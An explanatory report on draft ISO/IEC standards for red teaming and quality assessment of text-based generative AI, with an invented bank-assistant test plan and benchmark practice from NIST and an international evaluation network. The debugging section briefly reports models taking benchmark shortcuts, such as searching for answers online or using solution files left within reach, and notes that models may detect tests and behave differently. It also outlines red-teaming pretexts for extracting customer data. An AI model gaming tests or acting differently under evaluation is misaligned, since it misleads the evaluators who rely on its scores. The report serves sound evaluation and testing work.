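# Quality Assessment and Red Teaming of Prompt-Based Generative AI in International Standards

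## The standards project and the terms it uses

Organisations that test chatbots follow no common method, so two testers can report results for the same chatbot that can't be compared. Suppose one team puts 1,000 fixed questions to a bank's customer-service assistant and finds that 1% of the answers are harmful. A second team gives five people a week to coax harmful answers out of the same assistant, and they succeed in 40% of their attempts. Both figures may well be correct, but a buyer who sees only the percentages learns very little about the assistant, because the teams asked different questions, counted different things, and may never have agreed on what makes an answer harmful.

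ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are preparing two documents that address this problem. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 covers the quality of systems that receive a text prompt and return text, and treats safety as part of quality. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 covers red teaming, which is adversarial probing of an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Both belong to the 42119 series on AI testing and are called Part 8 and Part 7 for short.

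Neither draft is public. Outsiders know their content from the scope statements that standards bodies publish, the project proposal for Part 8, and a few accounts by participants. The proposal is the most detailed source, but it records what the proposers wanted before drafting began, and the text may have changed since.

*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, a proposal posted for comment by BSI, the British standards body, describes assessment methods as "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them". It also reports that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants a standard. Existing general documents on AI testing apply to any type of AI and give no specific guidance for a system whose output is "less bounded and predictable". The proposers hoped for consistent and reproducible assessments with comparable results. They chose to state objectives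 in Part 8 rather than figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so two testers who both follow it could still run tests of very different size.

### The committees

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is responsible for the work. JTC 1 is ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and its members are national standards bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany.

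Another subcommittee, SC 7, covers software and systems engineering, including software testing. In April 2021 SC 42 proposed that the two collaborate on testing AI systems. They now share Joint Working Group 2, which is responsible for Part 7 and Part 8. In November 2024 the group's conveners were Adam Smith for SC 42 and Stuart Reid for SC 7, both from BSI. SC 7's influence shows in the published scope of Part 7, which aligns red teaming with existing software-testing processes "as appropriate".

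National bodies and partner organisations nominate the experts in a working group. Under the Directives, the procedural rules that ISO/IEC (2026) publish, experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. National bodies express their positions later, when they vote. The content of a draft therefore depends heavily on who takes part in writing it. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes part in the work on Part 8 and has invited others to join, saying that "standards are made by those in the room". The consortium has a stake in the outcome, as it reported that Parts 2 and 3 of the series cite its benchmarks as examples.

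### From proposal to publication

A national body or another committee can propose a project. The committee's participating members, which are the national bodies with a vote, normally have twelve weeks to decide. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving members must also commit experts to the work. The committee then registers the project, which appears in catalogues as an "approved work item" with the stage code 20.00. The working group develops a working draft until it reaches consensus, which the Directives define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity.

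The next steps depend on the type of document. An International Standard usually goes to the whole committee for comment and then to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote on an enquiry draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group then makes technical changes, there is normally another vote.

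A technical specification has a shorter path to publication, because the committee may skip the comment round and approve it in a single eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority. ISO/IEC reserve this type mainly for subjects still under development. ISO describes it as a document for immediate use and for collecting feedback, and the committee may later turn it into an International Standard. It can contain requirements that bind anyone who claims to follow it. The Directives also permit competing technical specifications that offer different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. This limits a project that aims for comparability, because the committee could still publish a second method alongside Part 8.

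The shorter path can still take years. Part 2 of the series, an overview of AI testing, is the best guide to the pace. It took three years and nine months from registration to publication. *ISO/IEC CD TS 42119-2*, from the catalogue service Genorma, dates the registration to February 2022 and the start of the committee ballot to December 2024. The draft's cover in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the final vote ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and publication followed that November. Under the 2026 Directives, ISO and IEC now automatically cancel any project that has spent more than 36 months in the work programme without reaching the approval stage. Counted from registration, that limit falls in April 2028 for Part 7 and September 2028 for Part 8.

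### The family of documents

Parts 7 and 8 build on older and broader texts. The oldest is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a software testing series that ISO and IEC publish with the engineers' association IEEE. Its first four parts apply to any software and cover concepts, test processes, test documentation and test design techniques. Part 2 of the AI series, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, explains how to use them on AI systems, starting from the risks that a given system poses. The preview in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that Part 2 makes the 29119 parts on processes and documentation normative references, which means that some or all of their content counts as requirements. A tester who claims to follow Part 2 must therefore also meet requirements from the older series.

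ISO/IEC 23282 comes from a different group, which SC 42 shares with ISO's committee on language and terminology. It specifies how to evaluate natural language processing systems (software that handles human language). According to the scope in the Finnish standards body's call for comments, SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), the standard covers only measuring the quality of a system's results "to assess its functional suitability", or roughly whether the system does its job. The committee draft stage closed in December 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's *ISO/IEC CD 23282*. The enquiry draft went out for public comment in the autumn of 2026, and both SFS and DIN (2026) set 4 November as the closing date.

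The two projects overlap. The Part 8 proposal acknowledges that 23282 already covers the systems it targets, and it proposes to use 23282 as a normative reference and concentrate on the gaps. Part 8 therefore depends on a text that was still open to change in late 2026. It also builds on Part 7, which is unfinished too.

The dates for Parts 7 and 8 in the table come from ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* and from the project pages of DIN, the German standards body. DIN's page for Part 8 is titled *Artificial intelligence*.

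| Document | Subject | Type | Latest confirmed stage | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, Parts 1 to 4 | Testing of software in general | International Standard | Published | ISO/IEC |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical specification | Published November 2025 | ISO |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (Part 7) | Red teaming of all types of AI system | Technical specification | Approved work item since 15 April 2025; unchanged in late August 2026 | DIN |
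| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 (Part 8) | Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems | Technical specification | Approved work item since 12 September 2025; unchanged in July 2026 | DIN |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of natural language processing systems | International Standard | Enquiry draft; public comment closed 4 November 2026 | DIN |

These listings would not show a ballot on Part 7 or Part 8 that opened in the autumn of 2026. In June 2026, ISO noted in its catalogue that a working group had prepared a draft of Part 8. That is consistent with the preparatory stage but does not show how complete the draft was.

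### Singapore and Part 8

Part 7 came five months before Part 8. Its published scope covers guidance and recommendations on planning, carrying out and reporting red-teaming exercises for any kind of AI. The published scope of Part 8 covers a narrower range of systems but uses stronger language, offering "requirements and guidance". A tester can claim to have met a requirement, but can claim only to have taken guidance into account.

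The public heard about Part 8 mainly through Singapore. On 20 April 2026 SC 42 opened a five-day plenary meeting there, its first in Southeast Asia, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts expected. The same day, two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Enterprise Singapore, announced in a joint press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), that Singapore had "put forward" Part 8 to standardise how organisations test generative AI, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. The project was already seven months old, so the national bodies had already voted to accept it.

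The claim that Singapore wrote the proposal comes from the agencies themselves, as BSI's posting does not name a proposer, but there is little reason to doubt it. The agencies say Part 8 builds on earlier Singaporean work: the AI Verify toolkit, a starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and a "sandbox" for trying out assurance methods. The proposal also mentions Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore, alongside Inspect, its British counterpart.

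Part 8 appears to be the first single document specific to generative AI that combines benchmarking and red teaming and treats safety as part of the result, though it covers only systems that work in text. IMDA and EnterpriseSG made a broader claim, calling it "the first international standard of its kind" for the testing of generative AI, and the press release refers to generative AI in general. However, the document will be a technical specification, which requires less agreement than an International Standard. Part 7 entered the programme earlier and applies to all AI systems, including generative AI, while 23282 is further along and also covers text-generating systems.

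The agencies also wrote that Part 8 "enhances the reproducibility and comparability of results" and that this will raise trust and make adoption safer. Part 8 is still being drafted, so these statements can only describe aims. Participants also emphasize different parts of the work. The published scope names only one method, red teaming. After the committee's 2025 plenary in Sydney, MLCommons described Part 8 first as an attempt to settle what makes a benchmark useful, and mentioned red teaming second. MLCommons builds benchmarks, so its emphasis may reflect its own contribution more than the balance of the draft.

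### Basic terms

Part 8's own definitions are not public, but the proposal and the published Part 2 fix the main terms well enough to work with.

A prompt-based text-to-text system takes written input and uses a generative model to write new text in response. The bank's assistant is one, but a program that draws pictures from a written description is not. The proposers listed chatbots, summarisation, code generation and, somewhat surprisingly, recommender systems as typical uses. "Quality" has a broad meaning in all of these, so an assistant has a quality defect if it misstates an interest rate or explains how to launder money.

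Testing a model is different from testing a system. In Part 2, ISO/IEC define an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge", which is broad enough to include the handwritten rules of an old expert system. In a chatbot, the model is the trained network. The system consists of that network, the operator's instructions, any filters, the data sources it can consult and the interface the customer uses. If the bank adds a filter that blocks account numbers, the system changes but the model does not. Testing the model alone can reveal failures that no customer would see, or miss failures that the bank's instructions cause. The title and scope of Part 8 both refer to systems.

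A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule chosen in advance, such as 500 questions about mortgage rules with an answer key. Everyone who runs it asks the same questions and marks the answers by the same rule. The proposal for Part 8 distinguishes benchmarking from red teaming by this "pre-defined target or criteria".

The proposers describe red teaming, which has no such script, as an "adversarial and dynamic process" that draws on the ingenuity of people or of other models. A tester might ask the bank's assistant for another customer's balance, be refused, and try again in the role of a fraud investigator. Each prompt depends on the last answer, so two testers who start with the same prompt may go on to try very different attacks. For Part 8, the proposers limited the term to attacks made through prompts, which excludes, for example, tampering with a model's training data.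 They regard red teaming and benchmarking as complementary and want the document to set out the advantages and limits of each.

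## From a list of risks to a test plan

Whether a system is good enough depends on what people will use it for. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines verification as confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A chatbot built to hold a polite conversation could pass verification but fail validation once customers rely on it to choose a mortgage. The assessor therefore starts from the intended use and lists what could go wrong in it. The assessor then matches each risk to a quality characteristic, writes a test objective based on it, and chooses the coverage and the method.

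In this invented example, a retail bank puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts, cards, mortgages and loans. The system consists of a language model bought from a developer, the bank's instructions, filters on incoming and outgoing text, and a search function that fetches passages from the bank's product documents. The assistant can also look up customer records, but it should show customers only their own records, and only after they log in. It can suggest a product or refer someone to an adviser, but it can't approve a loan or move money.

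The bank worries that the assistant might make false statements, produce toxic text such as insults or threats, treat groups of customers differently without good reason, or disclose personal data. The ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8 lists all four risks. It describes false statements (hallucination) and toxicity at scale as risks that generative AI introduces, and bias and disclosure as older risks that generative AI makes worse.

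### Finding and ranking the risks

Part 2 treats risk as a combination of the probability of a negative event and its severity. ISO/IEC describe a process similar to most risk management: identifying the risks, working out the consequences and likelihood of each, combining the two into a level of exposure, ranking the risks, and deciding how to treat them. Testers can find risks by going through the system's functions or by using checklists.

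Testers can also ask where in the system a failure would start. A false interest rate might come from the model, which can invent a plausible figure, or from a product sheet that the bank forgot to update. Testing the model alone would not reveal the outdated sheet, so this risk requires a test of the whole system.

ISO/IEC suggest estimating likelihood from factors that apply to any software project, such as staff capabilities and the system's complexity. Singapore's agencies name IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), as a basis for Part 8. Its risk factors are more specific. Severity rises if the application works in a high-stakes field, affects vulnerable people, is open to the public or connects to other systems. Failures become more likely if users can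 type anything, if nobody reviews the output, or if further training has weakened the model's safeguards.

The bank's assistant rates poorly on several of these factors because it is open to the public, accepts free text, connects to customer records and answers without human review. Disclosure is probably its most severe risk, and false statements are probably its most frequent. Bias would matter more if the assistant could approve loans, but it could still lead the assistant to steer some customers towards worse products.

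Risks rank differently in other applications. IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot that summarises patient histories and advises on triage. Inaccuracy and bias are serious concerns there, while data leakage matters less because outsiders can't reach the chatbot. Even so, IMDA recommends a small test for risks that seem minor. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, ranked wrong figures as its top risk. It also worried about leaks of client data and about users who might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions. IMDA lists such manipulation under a fifth risk, vulnerability to adversarial prompts. For the bank, it is simpler to treat these prompts as one way of causing the other four failures.

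Testing is not always the best way to treat a risk. ISO/IEC also mention accepting the risk, transferring it or preparing a contingency plan. If the assistant doesn't need home addresses, the bank can remove them from the records the assistant reads, which protects them better than testing. IMDA likewise considers it most effective to keep sensitive data from reaching the application.

Treating one risk can also create another. A stricter filter on personal data, for example, may prevent customers from seeing their own balance. The plan therefore needs to cover what the assistant should do as well as what it shouldn't. According to ISO/IEC, testers don't have to choose between risks and requirements, because failing to meet stakeholders' requirements is itself a major risk for most projects.

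### Matching risks to quality characteristics

A quality characteristic is a property that a system should have to some degree, such as confidentiality. Matching each risk to a characteristic narrows down the kind of test needed, because Part 2 defines a test type as testing "focused on specific quality characteristics". The full list of characteristics also helps reveal gaps. For example, an assessor who has thought only about harmful answers may notice that nobody has planned to test how the assistant handles misspelt questions.

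The list for AI systems is in ISO/IEC 25059. Its 2023 edition remains in force, and Europe adopted it unchanged in 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). Voting on a draft second edition closed on 12 March 2026, and in June the ISO/IEC catalogue still listed it as a draft. The listing for the European version of the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), gives a publication date of July 2027.

The draft contains a model of product quality with nine characteristics, among them functional suitability, reliability, security and safety. Another model, quality in use, deals with the effects of a system in the setting where people use it. Three of the bank's risks fit into these models fairly well:

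- False statements come under functional correctness, a part of functional suitability. A system has it to the degree that it "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". A note adds that AI systems do not usually achieve this in all circumstances, so the bank has to decide how much error it will tolerate.
- Disclosure of personal data comes under confidentiality, a part of security. Privacy also appears in the quality-in-use model.
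- Bias comes under "societal and ethical risk mitigation" in the quality-in-use model, which includes fairness.

Toxic output has no obvious place in the quality models. The draft has safety as a main characteristic, which is missing from the product characteristics in the 2023 edition. But its components, such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning", are better suited to a machine that could injure someone than to a chatbot that insults a customer. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, noted that the models do not include toxicity and that organisations may add their own characteristics. He tentatively placed a measure for detecting toxic text under functional correctness. An assessor could just as well choose societal and ethical risk mitigation, so two reports could list the same insult under different characteristics. The proposers of Part 8 say that quality "encompasses safety",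 but the published quality models don't yet show what this means for text.

ISO/IEC TS 25058, the companion guide, covers how to evaluate each characteristic. For functional correctness, ISO/IEC (2024) suggest methods such as expert panels, comparison with a similar system, scenarios written by stakeholders and field trials. They also list metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between inputs and outputs. For example, the bank could ask about the same savings account in five different wordings and check that the assistant gives the same interest rate each time. This works without an answer key, but an assistant that repeats the same wrong rate five times would pass.

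Much of the guide applies to older forms of machine learning, such as its advice on classification thresholds. For many characteristics, it only refers to another standard. A second edition is in preparation and, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue, will add a set of quality measures.

### Objectives, coverage and method

A useful test objective is a statement that a test result could contradict. "The assistant never reveals one customer's data to another" qualifies because a single leaked account balance would disprove it, while "The assistant handles personal data responsibly" is too vague to disprove.

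Coverage describes which situations the test includes. Testers of conventional software often divide inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, a technique called equivalence partitioning, and report the share of groups they have tested. For a form that asks for a loan amount, three tests might cover every group: one amount below the minimum, one within the permitted range and one above the maximum. Free text has no such natural divisions, so testers have to invent the groups, and "full coverage" means only that they tested everything on their own list. IMDA recommends considering both breadth (the range of topics, users and wordings) and depth (including edge cases and repeated runs).

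The test method depends largely on how predictable the failures are. IMDA recommends benchmarks for foreseeable risks, and adds red teaming for rare failures and for long conversations in which the assistant's behaviour may change. It advises testing the whole application's output first, then its components. Component tests can be useful even when the output looks fine, because the assistant may have given the right answer after retrieving the wrong document.

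The Starter Kit applies this to each risk. For false statements, testers write questions with expected answers and break long responses into separate claims. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the expected answer about repaying a mortgage early contains five claims, and the assistant makes four, three of which match, precision is 75% and completeness is 60%.

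If a question has no expected answer, testers can check whether the bank's documents support each claim in the response. This is a weaker test of truth, since a claim can match an outdated document. IMDA also recommends testing with questions outside the application's field, which a customer-service assistant should decline.

For toxic output, testers first define what counts as undesirable. IMDA includes both open slurs and veiled remarks, such as sarcasm about an ethnic group, and suggests prompts that range from harmless to malicious. Public benchmarks are a reasonable start but may miss local slang. An assistant can also avoid toxic output by refusing to answer, so the test needs harmless prompts that look alarming, such as "How do I kill a standing order?" for the bank.

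Testers can check for bias in two main ways. Parity testing compares results across groups, for example whether the assistant gives wrong advice to women more often than to men. It requires a known correct outcome for every case, which the bank may not have for product suggestions. Perturbation testing changes one detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answer changes. For example, the tester might submit the same question under two names that suggest different ethnic origins.

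Asenion, an AI assurance company, used a similar design to test a tool that scores job interviews, keeping the candidates' answers fixed and varying only their gender and race. Such a test can show that the system reacts to a detail, but not how often real customers would be worse off as a result. Testers must also decide which details can legitimately change the answer. Age, for instance, may be relevant to a 30-year mortgage.

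IMDA uses a bank to illustrate the risk of disclosure. A chatbot for staff may need to give a customer-service representative an account number, but revealing clients' financial details through a public chatbot would be an immediate violation. IMDA advises aiming most prompts at specific information the application can access and including a few general ones, such as "Give me a credit card number". Testers can also plant made-up records in the data and check whether they appear in the answers. The bank could create fictitious customers to avoid exposing real ones.

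Applied to the invented bank, these choices give the following plan.

| Risk | Test objective | Coverage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Statements about the bank's products are correct, and the assistant declines questions outside banking | Accounts, cards, mortgages and loans; common questions and those where an error is costly; clear, vague and misspelt wording; unrelated topics | Benchmark with expected answers, checked claim by claim |
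| Toxic output | The assistant does not insult, threaten or demean anyone, and still answers harmless questions that sound alarming | Open and veiled abuse; polite, angry and malicious users; local slang; single prompts and long conversations | Benchmark, followed by red teaming in long conversations |
| Bias | Customers in the same financial position receive equivalent information and suggestions, whatever their sex, ethnic origin or religion | All product types; details stated openly or implied by names and life events; combinations of details | Benchmark of paired prompts that differ in one detail or one combination |
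| Disclosure of personal data | The assistant reveals a customer's data to nobody else, and gives customers their own data after login | Balances, transactions and contact details; users logged in and logged out; direct requests, pretexts and gradual questioning | Red teaming with fictitious customer records, plus a benchmark of direct and legitimate requests |

### Why Part 8 sets objectives and not numbers

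The plan above doesn't specify how many prompts to use, and the ISO/IEC proposal also leaves such figures out of its "qualitative, objective-driven specification". If the drafters have kept to this approach, Part 8 could require a tester to address disclosure and justify the coverage, but not to write a particular number of prompts.

The proposal doesn't explain this choice, but related documents suggest a reason. ISO/IEC's guide to evaluating AI quality gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these "vary depending on the nature of each system". IMDA rejects a universal baseline for a similar reason. An invented fact does little harm in a poetry application, but one from a medical chatbot may injure a patient. Part 8 is meant to cover both kinds of use, so any single minimum would be too high for some systems and too low for others. A minimum also might not lead to varied tests,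 because a tester could meet a requirement of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 versions of the same question.

These are good reasons, but the choice makes results harder to compare, and comparable results were one of the proposers' main aims. Two banks could follow the same objectives with prompts of very different difficulty. Shared objectives can make the banks' test plans comparable. For example, a reader could check that both banks tested for disclosure to logged-out users. Comparing their failure rates would also require similar prompts, scoring and test conditions.

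Trenta draws much the same line. An organisation can always rate a product against its own targets, he argues, but comparing different products is difficult even when they perform the same task. His formula for an overall quality score illustrates one reason:

Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ · Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here W is the weight given to a characteristic, M is a measured value and B is the best recorded value for that measure. Suppose an assistant reaches 0.9 of the best value for correctness and 0.6 for confidentiality, with one measure for each. An assessor who gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and confidentiality 0.3 gets a score of 0.81. With the weights reversed, the score is 0.69, although the assistant and the measurements are the same. A single score can also stay high despite a serious leak if the assistant answers many mortgage questions correctly.

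Singapore's own guide is slightly more specific about numbers than the Part 8 proposal. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but stresses that there is no "magic number". It also recommends a set of core benchmarks that could serve as a common reference for similar applications. However, it offers none for bias in decisions or for data leakage, because it considers both too dependent on context. Two of the bank's four risks therefore have no shared benchmark, even in the programme from which Part 8 grew. IMDA lists comparing results and thresholds across applications as future work.

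Shared software doesn't remove the problem either. In the AI Verify Foundation's guide to the Moonshot tool, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user selects a test for data disclosure, chooses the number of prompts and receives a grade from A to E. Two applications could both earn an A after tests of very different size. Part 8 could reduce this problem without setting a minimum by requiring testers to publish the number of prompts, how they selected them and how they scored the answers. Its published scope includes best practices for documentation but doesn't show whether these details will be mandatory.

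## Benchmark testing, step by step

The bank's plan includes a benchmark for each of its four risks, alone or alongside red teaming. Outsiders can't read Part 8's instructions for running one, but three related documents show the usual procedure.

The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, released the draft on 30 January 2026. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre called the practices preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The guide still appears to be a draft. The centre's list of updates on the NIST website showed no final version in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because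 the list doesn't seem to include the January draft either.

The second document is the *Best Practice* guide on automated evaluation, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The third is ISO/IEC 23282, the unfinished standard on language-processing systems that the proposers of Part 8 want to build on. Its scope appears in ISO/IEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*.

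| Stage | NIST AI 800-2 | The Network's document | ISO/IEC 23282 (published scope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Covered | Covered | Limited to functional suitability |
| Choosing a test | Benchmarks | Existing tests only | Evaluation methods in general |
| Running the test | Covered | Covered | Covered, with requirements for metrics and technical resources |
| Interpreting the results | Covered, under analysis and reporting | Out of scope | Guidance |
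| Red teaming | Outside its subject | Out of scope | Not mentioned |

NIST and the Network agree on nearly every step they both cover, but this is not independent confirmation, because the Network based much of its guide on NIST's draft. CAISI also hosted the December 2025 meeting where the Network's members worked out their first points of consensus, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

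The Network leaves out red teaming, the interpretation of results, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the bank's concerns are about propensity. For example, almost any language model can produce an insult, so the bank wants to know how often its assistant will. The steps below are still useful for such a test, but the Network wrote them mainly for tests of what a model can do.

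### Defining the property

Testers first decide why they are testing, then define what the Network calls the "measurement construct", the ability or property that the score should represent. The bank might choose "the share of customers' questions about current mortgages that the assistant answers without a false statement". This leaves out savings accounts, so a good score would not support claims about them. It also combines two abilities, finding the right product sheet and reading it correctly. The bank should score these separately if it wants to know which one needs improvement.

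Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. If the bank uses a multiple-choice exam for mortgage advisers, the assistant could score 95% and still mislead customers, who ask vague questions and don't provide possible answers. The Network warns that automation encourages this mismatch between test and property, because testers drift towards properties that a machine can score easily.

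The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, encountered the problem when testing whether language models that recommend houses steer buyers by race. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations argued that existing benchmarks can't detect such discrimination because they were not designed to. A model could therefore do well on a general test of bias and still steer buyers. The letter gives no scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens. NFHA asked NIST to make testers record whether a benchmark can reveal unequal results in the sector concerned. The request would matter to the bank because the letter names lending as a priority alongside housing.

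### Choosing and inspecting the questions

Most evaluators begin by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are ready to run in software such as Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, the Network advises them to write down what it is supposed to measure and, where possible, to read the questions themselves. They should also record how the benchmark relates to their objective. Questions about the bank's own mortgages would measure the property directly, but a general finance exam is only related to it, so the bank would need evidence that a high score on the exam predicts correct answers to customers.

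The difficulty of the questions also has to suit the purpose of the test. A human baseline helps in interpreting the results, because a score of 90% means something different if the bank's trained staff get 98% on the same questions than if they get 80%.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Questions about interest rates are structured and verifiable, but the bank must update its answer key whenever a rate changes. Veiled insults are harder to benchmark because people disagree about what counts as one.

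Contamination occurs when a model has seen test items in training, so it can recall answers it could not have worked out. For example, 200 of the 500 questions in the bank's benchmark might come from a public website that the model's developer used as training data. If the assistant gets 95% of those right and 70% of the other 300, its overall score is 80%, but 70% is the better guide to how it will handle new questions. This comparison is uncertain, since the public questions may be easier. The bank also may not know which questions the developer used.

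The usual protection is to keep the questions or answers private. NIST withholds the test data from developers in a voluntary testing programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders who can't read the questions can't check construct validity for themselves.

Saturation is the point at which scores are too high to separate good models from better ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1%, so the test was too hard to rank them. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one of two test setups, which no later model can beat. On the other setup, the benchmark could still separate models.

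### Identical conditions or the best conditions

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the prompt wording, model settings and scoring method. Testers need to settle it before the final run, or they may be tempted to choose the version that gives the result they hoped for.

The Network distinguishes how answers are scored from how a model produces them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the testers want to learn. Identical conditions prevent testers from favouring one model, but a prompt that suits one may confuse another, making its low score a poor measure of its abilities. Testers can instead find the best conditions for each model. This gives a better estimate of what each can do, but the scores then also depend on how much skill and time the testers put into each one.

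GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice can affect a score. The model scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Fable therefore beats Astra under identical conditions. Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% would be misleading, because only Astra's figure comes from an adapted setup.

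A company that plans to build its own software around Astra may care more about the 100% score, while one that plans to use it in a standard product learns more from the 70.3%. In the terms used for Part 8, the adapted setup also shifts the test from the model towards a system, and some of the extra 29.7 points are due to whoever adapted the setup.

The bank would face the same conflict if it compared its current model with a rival. It has probably adapted its instructions to the current model, so reusing them unchanged would put the rival at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and scoring for both models and allow the same number of attempts to improve each model's instructions.

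A bank that only wants to know whether its finished assistant is good enough has an easier choice, because it can test the assistant exactly as customers will use it. But the procedure for testing whole systems is less settled than the one for models. UK AISI, the British institute that coordinates the Network, reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* agreement that evaluators should test systems, but not on how to do it. Part 8 covers systems, so its drafters can't simply copy the existing guidance on models.

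### Elicitation trials

Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. A model may fail a question because it misread the instructions or put its answer in the wrong format, and better instructions can show that it is able to answer correctly. Testers can also tune the instructions so closely to their test questions that the improvement disappears on other questions.

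To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five questions, which testers use to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, on which they try out different prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which they leave unseen until the final run.

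With 500 questions, the bank could use 5 to explore, 375 to tune and 120 for the result it reports. If it instead tried 20 versions of its instructions on all 500 questions and reported the best score, the winning version's lead would be partly due to luck, and customers would get a slightly worse assistant than the reported score suggested. The split also makes the reported score less certain, because it comes from 120 questions rather than 500. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a tester with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

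Several settings can change the score even when the questions stay the same. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and answers can vary even when testers set it to zero. Reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers, usually improves results but costs more. The score can also depend on which company hosts the model, because two hosts can set different limits on the length of text, or one may compress the model to save money. The Network wants testers to record all of these settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. The bank would leave the safeguards on, as it will for customers. A tester who wants to know what a criminal could do with the underlying model might switch them off.

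### Running and debugging the test

The Network advises trying a few questions before running the full test. This trial can reveal problems, such as a program that saves only half of each answer, before the bank pays for thousands of answers. Testers should keep a complete record of the final run, including every prompt and response, the model version, the settings and the version of the test code. If another language model scores the answers, they should also keep its decisions, because automated judges make mistakes.

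Even with good records, testers may be unable to repeat a test. NFHA found that an evaluation stops working if the company behind its judge model withdraws the model, and recommended that testers plan in advance how they would replace it.

Debugging means looking for faults in the test itself, mainly by reading transcripts. A score can be too high because the model found a shortcut. The Network's examples include models that searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files that testers had left where the models could access them. At the bank, someone might save the answer key in the same folder as the product documents, and the assistant's search function would retrieve it. The answers would look perfect, and only the transcript would show that they came from the key.

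Other faults lower the score, such as an assistant refusing harmless questions or a host running a faulty copy of the model. Testers can catch a faulty copy by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. NFHA relied on automated scoring in its housing test, but people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

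If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) can solve a task, report high confidence and still appear overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes such errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Removing the faulty tasks made nearly all the agents tested look better at predicting their own failures.

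Models may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. A model may detect the test without mentioning it, so reading transcripts can't rule this out. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has detected a test and discuss how this could affect the result. In the bank's case, a prompt labelled "toxicity test 14" could reveal the test, and the response may then differ from what an angry customer would receive.

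### Analysing the scores

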